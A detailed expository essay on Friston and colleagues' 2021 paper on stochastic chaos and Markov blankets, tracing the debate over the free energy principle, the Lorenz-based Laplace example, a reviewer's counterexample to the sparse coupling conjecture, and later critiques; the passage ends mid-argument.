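# Karl Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues on stochastic chaos and Markov blankets

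## What is a Markov blanket, and why did the free energy principle need an example?

*Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* is a mathematical physics paper by Karl Friston, Conor Heins, Kai Ueltzhöffer, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr, published in the journal *Entropy* in September 2021. It concerns systems that move partly by fixed rules and partly at random. Friston and colleagues examine whether one can still find a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between an inside and an outside, when the rules are chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly. Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, a proposal by Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, that one can describe anything that has a Markov blanket as if it inferred the causes of what affects it. Friston and colleagues conceded that earlier work had generally assumed the probability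 distributions this requires "without proof or demonstration", so they set out to derive a blanket from equations of motion.

Da Costa, the fourth author, was then a mathematician at Imperial College London, writing a doctorate under Friston and Grigorios Pavliotis, a specialist in random differential equations. In his thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), he recalls that the free energy principle had seemed to him a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations, and that he saw an opening for a mathematician. He was also first author of a companion work on what follows from assuming a blanket. Its small worked examples are the easiest introduction to the subject.

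### Noise, steady states and surprisal

The starting point is an equation of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

Here x is the state of the system, a list of numbers. The flow f(x) gives the direction and speed of the predictable part of the motion, and ω stands for random fluctuations, independent from one moment to the next, with variance 2Γ. If a single variable has f(x) = −x and Γ = 1, the flow pulls x back towards zero while the fluctuations keep pushing it away, so its exact path can't be predicted. But if thousands of copies run side by side, the histogram of their positions settles into a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, even though each copy keeps moving. This unchanging distribution, p(x), is the steady-state density. The Fokker–Planck equation uses f and Γ to describe how the density changes over time, and the steady state is the density at which that change stops.

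Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the steady-state density, ℑ(x) = −ln p(x). It is higher for states the system visits less often. In the one-variable example, it equals x²/2 plus a constant.

### The blanket

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of them says nothing more about the other. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, illustrate this with a chain of three variables: an external state η, a blanket state b and an internal state μ. Their steady-state density is Gaussian, with surprisal (up to a constant)

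ℑ = η² + b² + μ² + ηb + bμ.

The external and internal states are correlated, with a coefficient of 1/3, so an observer who sees only μ learns something about η. But no term in the formula multiplies η by μ. When b is fixed at any value, the surprisal splits into a part that contains only η and a part that contains only μ. The density then becomes a product, and the correlation disappears. An observer who already knows b therefore learns nothing more about η from μ, which makes b a Markov blanket.

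Writers on the free energy principle divide the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states do not influence, and active states, which the external states do not influence. Friston, Da Costa and Parr use a mercury thermometer as an example. The temperature of the surroundings is the external state, the temperature of the mercury is the sensory state, the volume of the mercury is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. Someone who knows the volume of the mercury learns nothing more about the height of the column from the temperature of the room.

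### Who influences whom, and who depends on whom

Much of the dispute around the free energy principle is about whether a Markov blanket can be inferred from a system's wiring. For example, if the room acts on the column only through the mercury, does it follow that the mercury is the blanket? Two matrices keep the premise about wiring separate from the conclusion about the blanket.

The Jacobian J collects the derivatives of the flow. Its entry J_uv = ∂f_u/∂x_v measures how strongly state v influences the rate of change of state u, and it is zero everywhere if v has no direct influence on u. The Hessian H collects the second derivatives of the surprisal, H_uv = ∂²ℑ/∂x_u∂x_v. If that entry is zero everywhere, the surprisal is the sum of a function that doesn't depend on x_u and one that doesn't depend on x_v, so the two states are independent given all the others. H is always symmetric, but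 J need not be, since one state can influence another without being influenced in return.

What connects them is the Helmholtz decomposition, which holds for any smooth flow with a smooth, everywhere positive steady-state density:

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ − Λ.

- The term −Γ∇ℑ runs downhill on surprisal, towards the states the system visits most. It offsets the scattering effect of the noise exactly, so that the density neither spreads nor shrinks.
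- The term Q∇ℑ is the solenoidal flow. Q is antisymmetric (swapping the indices of an entry flips its sign), and the motion it produces is therefore at right angles to the gradient, around the contours of equal probability. A film of the system run backwards would show the circulation going the other way, which is why this term makes the system irreversible in time.
- Λ is a bookkeeping correction for changes in Q and Γ from place to place. Its i-th component is the sum over j of ∂(Q − Γ)_ij/∂x_j, and it vanishes if both matrices are constant.

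With constant Q and Γ, differentiating the formula gives J = (Q − Γ)H. If there is also no solenoidal flow and the noise is independent across variables, J and H have zeros in the same places, and the tempting inference is correct. Solenoidal flow breaks this match, as Da Costa and colleagues show by adding a circulation between η and μ to their chain. The table gives the flow of each variable with and without this circulation, for Γ = 1/2.

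| Variable | Flow without circulation | Flow with circulation |
|---|---|---|
| External, η | −η − 0.5b | −η − 1.5b − 2μ |
| Blanket, b | −0.5η − b − 0.5μ | −0.5η − b − 0.5μ |
| Internal, μ | −0.5b − μ | 2η + 0.5b − μ |

In the right-hand column, the external and internal states drive each other directly, and more strongly than the blanket state drives either. But both columns have the same steady-state density, and therefore the same Hessian and the same Markov blanket. An observer with only snapshots of the system could not tell which column described it.

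### The principle and its missing step

The free energy principle builds on the blanket in the following way. For each blanket state there is an average internal state and a distribution of external states. In the chain, if b = 2, the internal state averages −1 and the external state follows a bell curve centred on −1. More generally both averages equal −b/2, so the average internal state gives the centre of the external distribution exactly. The function that leads from one average to the other is the synchronisation map. It exists whenever blanket states that share an average internal state also share an average external state. One can then treat an internal state μ as standing for a "belief" q about the external states, and define the free energy

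F = −ln p(b, μ) + D,

where D measures how far q is from the true distribution of external states given the blanket. In the chain D equals (μ + b/2)², which is zero when the internal state sits at its average. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, at any blanket state, the average internal state is the one that minimises F. Statisticians minimise the same quantity when they approximate a Bayesian inference too hard to compute, hence the talk of systems that look as if they infer. The proof takes the blanket as given.

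Friston had earlier argued, in *Life as we know it* (2013), that Markov blankets arise almost automatically. His argument, which he called a heuristic proof, starts from the short range of many physical forces. Subsystems far apart cannot act on one another, so whatever lies between them must form a blanket. A cell's surface would qualify, but a candle flame would not, because the streaming gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost as soon as it forms. On this view, anything with a lasting boundary, living or not, behaves as if it modelled its surroundings.

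Friston backed the argument with a simulated "primordial soup" of 128 subsystems, each with chaotic internal dynamics, that attracted, repelled and influenced their near neighbours. He recorded which subsystems had interacted late in the run and chose the eight most interconnected as internal. For the blanket he took every subsystem that influenced those eight, every subsystem they influenced, and everything else that influenced that second group. This method comes from the theory of Bayesian networks, where the arrows of a graph encode statistical dependence, but Friston's graph encoded influence. He also showed that the internal subsystems could predict the movements of some external ones, but correlation across a boundary can occur with or without a blanket. He did not compute the steady-state density, which would show whether there was one.

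In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) point out that the 2013 paper defines the blanket by a pattern of influences, that later papers define it by conditional independence, and that nobody had established how the two relate. They prove that neither implies the other, using linear systems of four variables, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. In one system, the external and internal states do not directly influence each other, the external state does not act on the active one, and the internal state does not act on the sensory one, which is the wiring Friston had asked for. Yet the Hessian entry for the external and internal states is −12/85, which leaves a correlation of about 0.15 between them after both blanket states are fixed. If one coupling strength is varied while the wiring stays the same,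 the entry is zero only at a few isolated values. They also give a system in which the external and internal states do influence each other and a blanket still exists, but only because they tuned a coupling to about −0.08.

Biehl and colleagues also split the 2013 argument into six steps and found that three fail even for systems with both the right wiring and a true blanket. Friston had simplified the flow of the internal and active states by dropping terms that need not be zero. There need not be a belief that depends on the internal state alone and has a free energy that reproduces the flow. Where such a belief does exist, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution. They added that none of this rules out the general idea.

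Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied that August in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They accepted that influence and independence do not in general imply each other, and narrowed the principle to blankets that arise together with sparse coupling, meaning that some direct influences are absent. They answered the objection to the last of the failed steps by saying that the beliefs belong to average internal states, not momentary ones, and that a gap between belief and truth does not matter so long as it stays roughly constant, because a constant does not alter the gradients that drive the motion. This preserves the equation of motion but gives less support for calling the motion "inference", since a belief could remain far from the truth and still satisfy the equation. Biehl and colleagues had already raised another problem with using averages. The average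 internal state for a given blanket state is a function of that blanket state, so it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the internal states rather than to the blanket.

More constructively, the reply gives conditions on the flow that do guarantee a blanket. Suppose that external states influence neither internal nor active states, and that Q has no entries linking the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. The flow of the internal and active states is then a fixed, invertible matrix times the gradient of surprisal with respect to those states. Since the flow does not depend on the external states, neither does the gradient, so its derivative with respect to an external state is zero. That derivative is the Hessian entry that has to be zero for a blanket. The argument is sound, and the counterexample with the −12/85 does not meet its conditions, because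 there Q links the external state to the active one with an entry of size 3/8.

But it requires knowing Q, which describes how the flow circulates around the contours of the steady-state density and cannot be seen in the wiring. In a linear system with known noise, J and Γ fix Q through a set of linear equations. In a nonlinear system, one generally has to find Q and the density together, and for most such systems nobody can write the density down. The reply also treats Q and Γ as effectively constant, but in the chaotic systems Friston and colleagues had in mind, variation in Q from place to place sustains the chaos. Friston built his own soup from subsystems of that sort.

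By the summer of 2021, researchers had proved what follows from a Markov blanket, shown that the expected pattern of connections often fails to produce one, and found a sufficient condition that was hard to check outside the linear case. An anonymous reviewer of Friston and colleagues' paper, whose report *Entropy* published alongside it, wrote that recent papers had cast doubt on the assumption and that a "non-trivial and non-linear worked example" would help a great deal. Friston and his four coauthors looked for one in the Lorenz equations, the textbook case of chaos, using a noisy substitute whose steady-state density is Gaussian by construction.

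## How did the paper build its chaotic system, and what did it report?

The Lorenz equations describe three quantities whose rates of change are

dx₁/dt = σ(x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = ρx₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃

dx₃/dt = x₁x₂ − βx₃.

The Lorenz equations drastically simplify the physics of a fluid heated from below. Friston and colleagues set σ = 10, β = 8/3 and ρ = 32. With these values, the path never settles. It traces a shape like a pair of butterfly wings, circling one of two points, at x₁ = x₂ = ±9.1 and x₃ = 31, and then crossing to the other at moments that are hard to predict far ahead.

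These equations contain no noise, so they have no smooth steady-state density from which to read a blanket. Friston and colleagues first tried to write the Lorenz flow in the Helmholtz form anyway, with polynomials for the surprisal and for the entries of Q and Γ. An exact solution exists, with surprisal

ℑ = h₅x₁x₂ + h₇x₃,

where h₅ and h₇ are constants. It reproduces the Lorenz flow at every point, but no probability density goes with it. The density would have to be e^(−ℑ), which grows without limit as x₃ runs off in one direction, so the total probability would be infinite. The noise makes no sense either. Matching the terms in x₁ and x₁x₃ forces the noise variance of the second variable to be proportional to ρ − x₃, which changes sign at x₃ = 32. The wings turn around points at x₃ = 31, so the path keeps crossing into a region where the variance would be negative.

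### The Gaussian substitute

Friston and colleagues therefore gave up exactness and fixed the noise in advance, with variances 2Γ of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. They kept the surprisal quadratic, which makes the density Gaussian, and let the entries of Q vary with position. Then they used least squares to choose the coefficients that brought the flow as close as possible to the Lorenz flow on a grid of 64 points, four along each axis, reaching 8 units either side of (0, 0, 28). The result is the Laplace system, named after the Laplace approximation, in which statisticians approximate a density with a Gaussian.

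The two flows are highly correlated at the 64 points but not identical. Nothing constrains the fit elsewhere, and the grid is so small that the two points the Lorenz path circles lie just outside it. A different grid or noise level would give a different Laplace system, and Friston and colleagues say they chose one whose attractor (the set on which the noise-free path ends up) resembled Lorenz's. They also fitted a version with a fourth-order surprisal and describe its motion as indistinguishable from the Lorenz system's. The density of that version is not Gaussian, and its Hessian changes from place to place. For the blanket they went back to the Gaussian version, where a Hessian entry that is zero at one point is zero everywhere.

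The motion can be complicated even when the steady state is Gaussian, because Q can still send the system on long detours. Friston and colleagues computed how a cloud of copies of the system released near (4, 4, 8) would spread. The cloud first moved away from the peak of the steady-state density, and reached the steady state only after about 16 seconds of simulated time.

In the single Laplace system, x₁ and x₂ are highly correlated and x₃ is independent of both, so there is nothing for a blanket to screen off. Friston and colleagues attribute the independence to the fact that x₃ does not influence x₁, although the mirror symmetry of the Lorenz equations would be enough to produce it in a Gaussian.

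### How chaotic is the substitute?

The evidence for chaos is an estimate of the attractor's dimension. It uses Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which nearby paths separate or converge, of which a three-variable system has three. The Kaplan–Yorke formula adds them up from the largest down for as long as the total stays positive, counts one dimension for each, and adds a fraction for the remainder. Friston and colleagues report exponents of 0.0766, 0.0056 and −0.1713, which give

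2 + (0.0766 + 0.0056)/0.1713 = 2.48.

For the Lorenz equations they quote 2.43, from a published formula.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mathematicians normally define a Lyapunov exponent by following two nearby paths for a long time and measuring how fast the gap grows. Friston and colleagues instead took the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point of a grid and averaged them, weighting each point by the steady-state density. An eigenvalue describes stretching at only one point. As the path moves on, the stretched direction turns, and the flow may squeeze it at the next point. A positive average therefore doesn't establish that paths diverge in the long run.

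The Kaplan–Yorke formula gives 2.43 for the Lorenz system when applied to the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the origin, an unstable resting point, but the dimension along actual paths is lower. *Analytical and Numerical Studies of Noise-induced Synchronization of Chaotic Systems* gives a largest exponent of about 0.9 at the neighbouring setting ρ = 28. The three Lorenz exponents always sum to −13.7, and one of them is zero for a path that never settles, so the last must be about −14.6 and the dimension about 2.06. The match between 2.48 and 2.43 therefore doesn't show that the Laplace system is chaotic, though it may well be.

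### Two coupled systems and their blanket

A single system has no Markov blanket, so Friston and colleagues coupled two, numbering the second system's variables x₄, x₅ and x₆. They added 5(x₄ − x₁) to the rate of change of x₁ and 5(x₁ − x₄) to that of x₄. These terms pull x₁ and x₄ together and are the only influence between the systems. Without noise, the two systems can synchronize perfectly.

They then fitted a Gaussian Laplace system to all six variables. Its Hessian has this pattern:

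| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | h₃ | h₅ | 0 | h₁₂ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | h₅ | h₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | h₁₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | h₁₂ | 0 | 0 | h₁₅ | h₂₀ | 0 |
| x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | h₂₀ | h₂₁ | 0 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h₂₈ |

Twelve of the fifteen pairs of variables have a zero. The other three pairs form a chain, x₂ – x₁ – x₄ – x₅, while x₃ and x₆ are independent of all the other variables. Friston and colleagues interpreted these zeros as an instance of their sparse coupling conjecture, under which two states in a large enough nonlinear system are conditionally independent if one does not influence the other.

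To read a partition from the table, they first chose x₅ and x₆ as the internal states. The only other variable with a nonzero entry in either row is x₄, which becomes the active state. The only remaining variable with a nonzero entry alongside x₄, x₅ or x₆ is x₁, which becomes the sensory state. That leaves x₂ and x₃ as the external states. Because the two systems are copies of each other, they could also have started from x₂ and x₃, which would swap inside with outside. Since x₃ and x₆ are independent of all the other variables, the blanket only has to account for the high correlation between x₂ and x₅, which disappears when x₁ and x₄ are known.

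Friston and colleagues checked the zeros by simulation. They ran the fitted equations 128 times for 500 seconds each and computed partial correlations, which measure the linear association between two variables after removing the effect of all the others. For x₃ and x₆, the partial correlation tended to 0 as the runs grew longer. For x₄ and x₅, which the Hessian links, it settled near −0.33. But the simulated system was built to have a Gaussian steady state with this Hessian, so correct code and long enough runs had to reproduce the zeros. The check therefore confirms the algebra and the numerics, but doesn't show whether the coupled Lorenz equations have the same independencies. Taken at face value, the −0.33 suggests a difference between the two systems, because it means that x₅ tends to be low when x₄ is high. In the Lorenz equations, the first variable always moves towards the second,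 which makes them positively correlated.

In the first round of review, the anonymous reviewer who had welcomed the idea of a worked example objected that a Gaussian fit discards all nonlinear dependences and that the true steady state has a butterfly shape even with noise added. The noisy Lorenz system in the study of noise-induced synchronisation kept its butterfly shape at high noise intensity, which supports the second point. The reviewer suggested simulating the original equations directly. Friston and colleagues instead added a disclaimer that they do not claim the Lorenz system or the coupled pair has a Markov blanket, only that a Laplace approximation to such systems does.

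### From the blanket to "sentience"

The next step was to link the inside to the outside. Friston and colleagues took x₅ as the internal state and x₂ as the external one, and asked for the average of each at a given value of the sensory state x₁. In a Gaussian these averages are the values at which the surprisal is lowest. For x₂ that means h₅x₁ + h₆x₂ = 0, so

E[x₂ | x₁] = −(h₅/h₆)x₁.

The internal state is two links further along the chain, so x₄ has to be averaged out as well. The two conditions are h₁₂x₁ + h₁₅x₄ + h₂₀x₅ = 0 and h₂₀x₄ + h₂₁x₅ = 0. Eliminating x₄ gives

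E[x₅ | x₁] = x₁ · h₁₂h₂₀/(h₁₅h₂₁ − h₂₀²).

Both averages are fixed multiples of x₁, so each is a fixed multiple of the other. Writing η for the average external state and μ for the average internal state, the synchronisation map is the straight line

η = −(h₅/h₆) · (h₁₅h₂₁ − h₂₀²)/(h₁₂h₂₀) · μ.

This derivation uses only the entries of the Hessian and does not depend on chaos. A linear system with the same Hessian would have the same map.

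The map also depends on conditioning on the sensory state alone. In the general lemma that Da Costa proves, the averages are conditioned on the whole blanket state, here the pair (x₁, x₄). Given both, the average of the internal state x₅ is −(h₂₀/h₂₁)x₄, and the average of the external state x₂ is still −(h₅/h₆)x₁. Two blanket states with the same x₄ but different x₁ therefore have the same average internal state but different average external states. This violates the condition for a synchronisation map, so the example has none under the general definition. Friston and colleagues obtain one by averaging over the active state.

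Friston and colleagues use this map to interpret the dynamics as inference. The average internal state identifies x₁, which fixes the distribution of x₂, a bell curve centred on η. They define the "belief" q that the average internal state encodes as this same distribution. That makes D, the gap between belief and truth, zero by definition, so the free energy equals the surprisal of the sensory, active and internal states. The part of the active and internal flow that descends the gradient of surprisal therefore also descends the gradient of free energy. Friston and colleagues call the move "a somewhat inflationary device".

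On this basis, Friston and colleagues write that internal states look as if they infer external ones, and suggest that this synchronisation may underlie an "elemental form of (autonomous or active) sentience in biology". "Infer" means very little here, because approximate inference consists of reducing D and this construction leaves nothing to reduce. Biehl and colleagues' objection to averages also applies, since one could attribute the belief to x₁ just as well as to x₅. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that anyone looking for the effect in data would have to average internal states over many occasions with the same sensory state. They point out that neuroscientists do almost the same when they average brain responses to find out what a region is specialised for.

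They give a second reading, which they call deflationary. The internal state is driven by the gradient h₂₀x₄ + h₂₁x₅, and the active state by h₁₂x₁ + h₁₅x₄ + h₂₀x₅. One can interpret these gradients as errors in predictions derived from a belief about x₂, or equally as the pull of each variable towards its long-run average, like a moth drawn to a flame while air currents push it off course. The equations of motion are the same under both readings, so no observation of the system could favour the prediction-error reading.

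### Is the inference in the system or in the description?

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) objected to this style of argument in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, six months before the paper appeared. They argue that the free energy principle is only a way to extend Bayesian inference to every domain using a Markov blanket, which is the trick of their title. They also argue that active inference, the accompanying account of perception and action, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

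The Lorenz example largely supports the first objection. Once the density is Gaussian and D is zero by definition, the inferential description follows for any system with this Hessian. A description that fits everything can't distinguish a system that perceives from one that doesn't, although the word "sentience" suggests that it can. It can still be useful, as the principle of least action is in mechanics. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on Raja and colleagues' article, accepts that their argument is valid but disputes one of its premises, and holds that later work on the free energy principle answers their argument.

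The other prominent objection concerns the blanket itself. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that writers on the free energy principle mistake a feature of a statistical model for a real boundary in the world, such as the edge of an organism. They call the first a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the second a "Friston blanket".

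Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. Spinal neurons fire when the patient's brain commands it or when a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon. If the brain's command is the internal state, the hammer belongs to its Markov blanket under the rules for Bayesian networks, because both cause the same neurons to fire. The hammer would then be part of the patient's interface with the world. They add that conditional independence depends on which variables the modeller included and how finely, so a Markov blanket can't be used to determine where an organism ends unless the model has already been justified on other grounds.

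The worked example fits their diagnosis. Its blanket is a feature of the model of the Lorenz equations, not of the equations themselves, as Friston and colleagues concede in their disclaimer. In a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Wiktor Rorot and three co-authors raise a practical difficulty. They write that methods of this kind need the full equations of motion at the outset. Anyone who has those equations, they argue, has already decided what the system is and learns little about its boundaries from the blanket.

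In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) answers Bruineberg and colleagues from an instrumentalist position, which treats scientific models as tools that need not mirror reality. He argues that, on this view, the two kinds of blanket do not differ deeply, and researchers are free to use blankets to model the boundaries of organisms. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) similarly denies that the principle must confuse map with territory, but grants that some applications could.

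This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but anyone who makes it gives up any claim to have discovered a boundary in nature. Ramstead proposes testing models of boundaries by comparing their Bayesian evidence, a score that is higher for models that predict the data well without needless complexity. For this example, that would mean scoring the Gaussian pair against rival models on data from the coupled Lorenz equations. Friston and colleagues instead generated their simulated data from the Gaussian pair.

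## If one state does not influence another, are the two conditionally independent?

The zeros in the coupled Laplace system's Hessian came from a fit to one example. Friston and colleagues wanted a general rule that would explain them and let anyone identify a Markov blanket from which states influence which. They proposed that two states are conditionally independent, given all the others, if at least one of them does not influence the other. This is a bold claim because it covers one-way influence. If x drives y but y does not drive x, then under the rule x and y are still conditionally independent.

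### The argument and its edge cases

The argument starts from the Helmholtz decomposition. Differentiating it gives the influence of state v on state u as

J_uv = Q_uv H_vv − Γ_u H_uv + other terms.

The other terms involve the remaining states and how Q changes with position. If v does not influence u, the left side is zero everywhere, so either every term on the right is zero or some of them cancel. Friston and colleagues treated cancellation as an "edge case", because terms that cancel at every point must have the same functional form. Without cancellation, every term must be zero. Since H_vv and Γ_u are positive, Q_uv and H_uv must both be zero, and a zero H_uv means that u and v are conditionally independent.

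They also offered the intuition that "knowing the motion of something tells you nothing about where it is." If x drives y, x helps predict how y will move, but on this view it carries no information about where y is now.

Friston and colleagues' submitted manuscript presented this rule as a general result about noisy systems. According to the review record published with the paper, the anonymous reviewer who had objected to the Gaussian fit at first assumed that the rule depended on that fit too. Friston and colleagues answered that it did not, so in the second round the reviewer tried the rule on the simplest system that came to mind.

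### A counterexample with two variables

The system is

dx/dt = −0.1x + noise

dy/dt = −y + x + noise,

with independent noise of variance 1 in each equation. Since y does not influence x, the rule predicts that the two are independent. (There are no other states to condition on.) The reviewer simulated 100 copies for 1,000 units of time and found a strong correlation, and a colleague of the reviewer then worked out the steady state exactly.

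The calculation is short. At the steady state, the variances and the covariance have stopped changing:

- For the variance of x, 1 − 0.2 Var(x) = 0, so Var(x) = 5.
- For the covariance, Var(x) − 1.1 Cov(x, y) = 0, so Cov(x, y) = 50/11.
- For the variance of y, 1 + 2 Cov(x, y) − 2 Var(y) = 0, so Var(y) = 111/22.

The correlation is about 0.905. Inverting the covariance matrix gives H_xy = −220/221 and H_yy = 242/221. With Γ = 1/2, the solenoidal entry that reproduces the flow is Q_xy = −5/11. (The reviewer's report has entries of size 10/11, on a different scaling.) The influence of y on x is then

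J_xy = Q_xy H_yy − Γ H_xy = −110/221 + 110/221 = 0.

Both terms are nonzero, and they cancel exactly. This does not depend on the specific decay rates. If 0.1 and 1 are replaced by any positive a and b, the covariance is 1/(2a(a + b)), which is never zero.

If both terms vanished separately, Q would be zero and H would be diagonal. J would then be diagonal too, so x could not influence y either. For two variables with linear flow, the argument therefore rules out the one-way influence it was supposed to describe.

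Cancellation is normal because the flow and the noise determine Q and the density, which take whatever values make the terms sum to zero. The reviewer pointed out that a solution in which the two leading terms vanish needs just as much of a coincidence, because the remaining terms must then sum to zero on their own.

The intuition about motion fails for a related reason. The motion of y depends on x − y, not on x alone. The effect of past values fades in about one unit of time for y and about ten for x, so y behaves like a running average of recent values of x, which are close to the present one. When x is high, y has usually had time to rise close to it. The past of x is a common cause of both present values.

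### From theorem to conjecture

Friston and colleagues accepted the point and restated the rule as the sparse coupling conjecture, limited to "sufficiently high-dimensional and nonlinear systems". The reviewer agreed that the paper had value on those terms. In the third round, however, the reviewer said that nonlinear terms were easy to add to the simulation and seemed to leave the correlation in place. If the conjecture was true, the number of dimensions had to matter, and the reviewer asked why it would.

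The published paper answers that cancellation becomes less likely as the system grows, because the number of constraints grows faster than the number of states. But at any given point, cancellation only requires the terms to sum to zero. The alternative is that every term is zero, which also becomes less likely in a larger system because there are more terms.

The conjecture is also false if taken literally. If we add a thousand nonlinear variables that do not interact with the reviewer's pair, x and y, the whole system becomes high-dimensional and nonlinear, but x and y remain as correlated as before. The conjecture can therefore only be about typical systems, and testing it requires specifying how systems are drawn, which Friston and colleagues do not do.

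### How often do linear systems have blankets?

The question has a fairly complete answer for linear systems. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) studied linear systems in which every variable decays at rate 1, receives noise of the same strength and influences the others only weakly. As the free energy principle requires, internal states influenced neither external nor sensory states, and external states influenced neither internal nor active ones. They then expanded the Hessian in powers of the coupling strengths.

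To first order, the entry linking external and internal states is zero, as a Markov blanket requires. To second order it is not. With one variable of each kind, and C_ηs for the strength with which the sensory state influences the external one (and so on), the expansion gives a partial correlation between inside and outside of roughly

(C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)/4.

Each product belongs to a blanket state that influences both sides. Such a state is the common cause the reviewer described. Fixing its present value does not fix its past values, which have already affected both the internal and external states. The sum is zero if the two products happen to cancel, or if the states form a ring in which each influences only the next, though stronger coupling in a ring generally brings the dependence back. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that few systems with this wiring have an exact blanket.

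If all these couplings are 0.1, the partial correlation is only about 0.005, so a weakly coupled system can come close to having a blanket. One-way influence gives a larger partial correlation. By the same expansion, it is about C_ηa/2 between an active state and the external state it drives, or 0.05 for the same coupling. Under the sparse coupling conjecture, it should be zero.

Their results also bear on the sufficient condition that Friston, Da Costa and Parr gave in 2021, which requires that Q have no entries linking the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. To first order, each entry of Q is proportional to the difference between the influences in the two directions. An active state that influences an external state without being influenced in return therefore produces an entry that the condition forbids. Removing these entries makes the influences between a system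 and its surroundings symmetric, at least to first order, and Aguilera and colleagues argue that living systems don't interact with their surroundings symmetrically.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues found another difficulty, even where a blanket exists. The free energy gradient describes the average flow of a state over all occasions when the blanket is in the same state. This differs from the motion of the average state, which changes as the blanket changes. The average flow leaves out the system's history, and in their simulations a path built by adding up average flows drifted away from the true average state, even with very weak noise.

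Friston replied in *Very particular* (2022) that living systems are not linear. In another comment, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel called the criticisms mathematically correct but argued that linear systems are a poor test, because on average they only settle towards a fixed point, and the principle offers little insight into that behaviour.

This defence fails for nonlinear systems with weak noise near a stable resting point, because they behave almost exactly like linear ones and the linear counterexamples carry over to them. Nonlinearity can help only in systems that move far from rest, such as chaotic ones. Even there, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, reported that sparse connections did not guarantee blankets in coupled Lorenz systems.

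### What exactly has to vanish?

Two of the five authors of the chaos paper then worked out the relation between wiring and independence themselves. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, show that in a linear system where internal states do not influence external ones, the two are conditionally independent if and only if

Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0,

where the sum runs over all states except the external ones. In the reviewer's example, with x as the external state and y as the internal one, the sum has a single term, −110/221, and the condition fails.

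If Q also has no entries across the boundary, which they call the canonical form, the condition reduces to Q_ηs H_sμ = 0. This holds automatically with the full wiring, as Friston, Da Costa and Parr had argued in their reply to Biehl and colleagues. So for linear systems, conditional independence depends only on whether Q has the canonical form, and Aguilera and colleagues had shown that it seldom does.

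In nonlinear systems Q can vary from place to place, and its derivatives add further terms. Heins and Da Costa remove these terms by requiring locality, which means that the entry of Q linking two states may depend only on those two states. If an internal state does not influence a sensory state, their Hessian entry must then be zero. Without locality, the derivatives of Q can offset a nonzero entry, so the two states may be conditionally dependent. The derivation already assumes the canonical form and a blanket between internal and external states, so it adds only the conditional independence of pairs with one-way influence.

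Heins and Da Costa suggest that locality may be natural in systems spread out in space, such as cells or groups of animals, whose parts interact only with their neighbours. That is plausible for the forces, but Q depends on the whole steady state. In the expansion by Aguilera and colleagues, Q generally has second-order entries between external and internal states that do not influence each other. The single Laplace system isn't local either, since its Q entry for x₂ and x₃ contains a term in x₁. Its Hessian still has zeros, so locality is not necessary for conditional independence.

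Friston, Da Costa and colleagues found "general agreement" with Aguilera and colleagues that causal coupling has no straightforward relationship to conditional independence. They left the question of whether realistic models satisfy their constraints to future work.

### Do more dimensions help?

Heins and Da Costa do identify one case where their condition would probably hold, a large system in which each state has only a few nonzero entries in Q and in H. The sum in the condition is then an inner product of two vectors that are mostly zeros, which will rarely have a nonzero entry in the same position. The probability that the condition holds would approach 1 as the system grows. They say that this depends on whether sparse Q and H are fair assumptions.

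But the argument assumes a sparse Hessian, which is most of what it is supposed to show. Suppose there are 1,000 states and each vector has five nonzero entries in random positions. Two vectors then have no nonzero positions in common about 97.5% of the time. But if only five entries in 1,000 are nonzero, a randomly chosen pair of states is already conditionally independent 99.5% of the time, by assumption. The positions also would not be random in a spatial system. For an external and an internal state on either side of a boundary, the nonzero entries would tend to fall on the same blanket states, so the vectors would tend to overlap for the very pairs whose conditional independence the argument needs to establish.

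Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, went further and announced a proof of Friston's conjecture. He calls the sum in Heins and Da Costa's condition the blanket index and divides it by the largest value it could take, which is h(n − 1) for n states if no term exceeds h in size. He assumes that the terms are independent of one another and zero on average. A standard inequality then gives

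P(|index|/h(n − 1) > ε) < 2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

so the relative index is almost certainly tiny in a large system.

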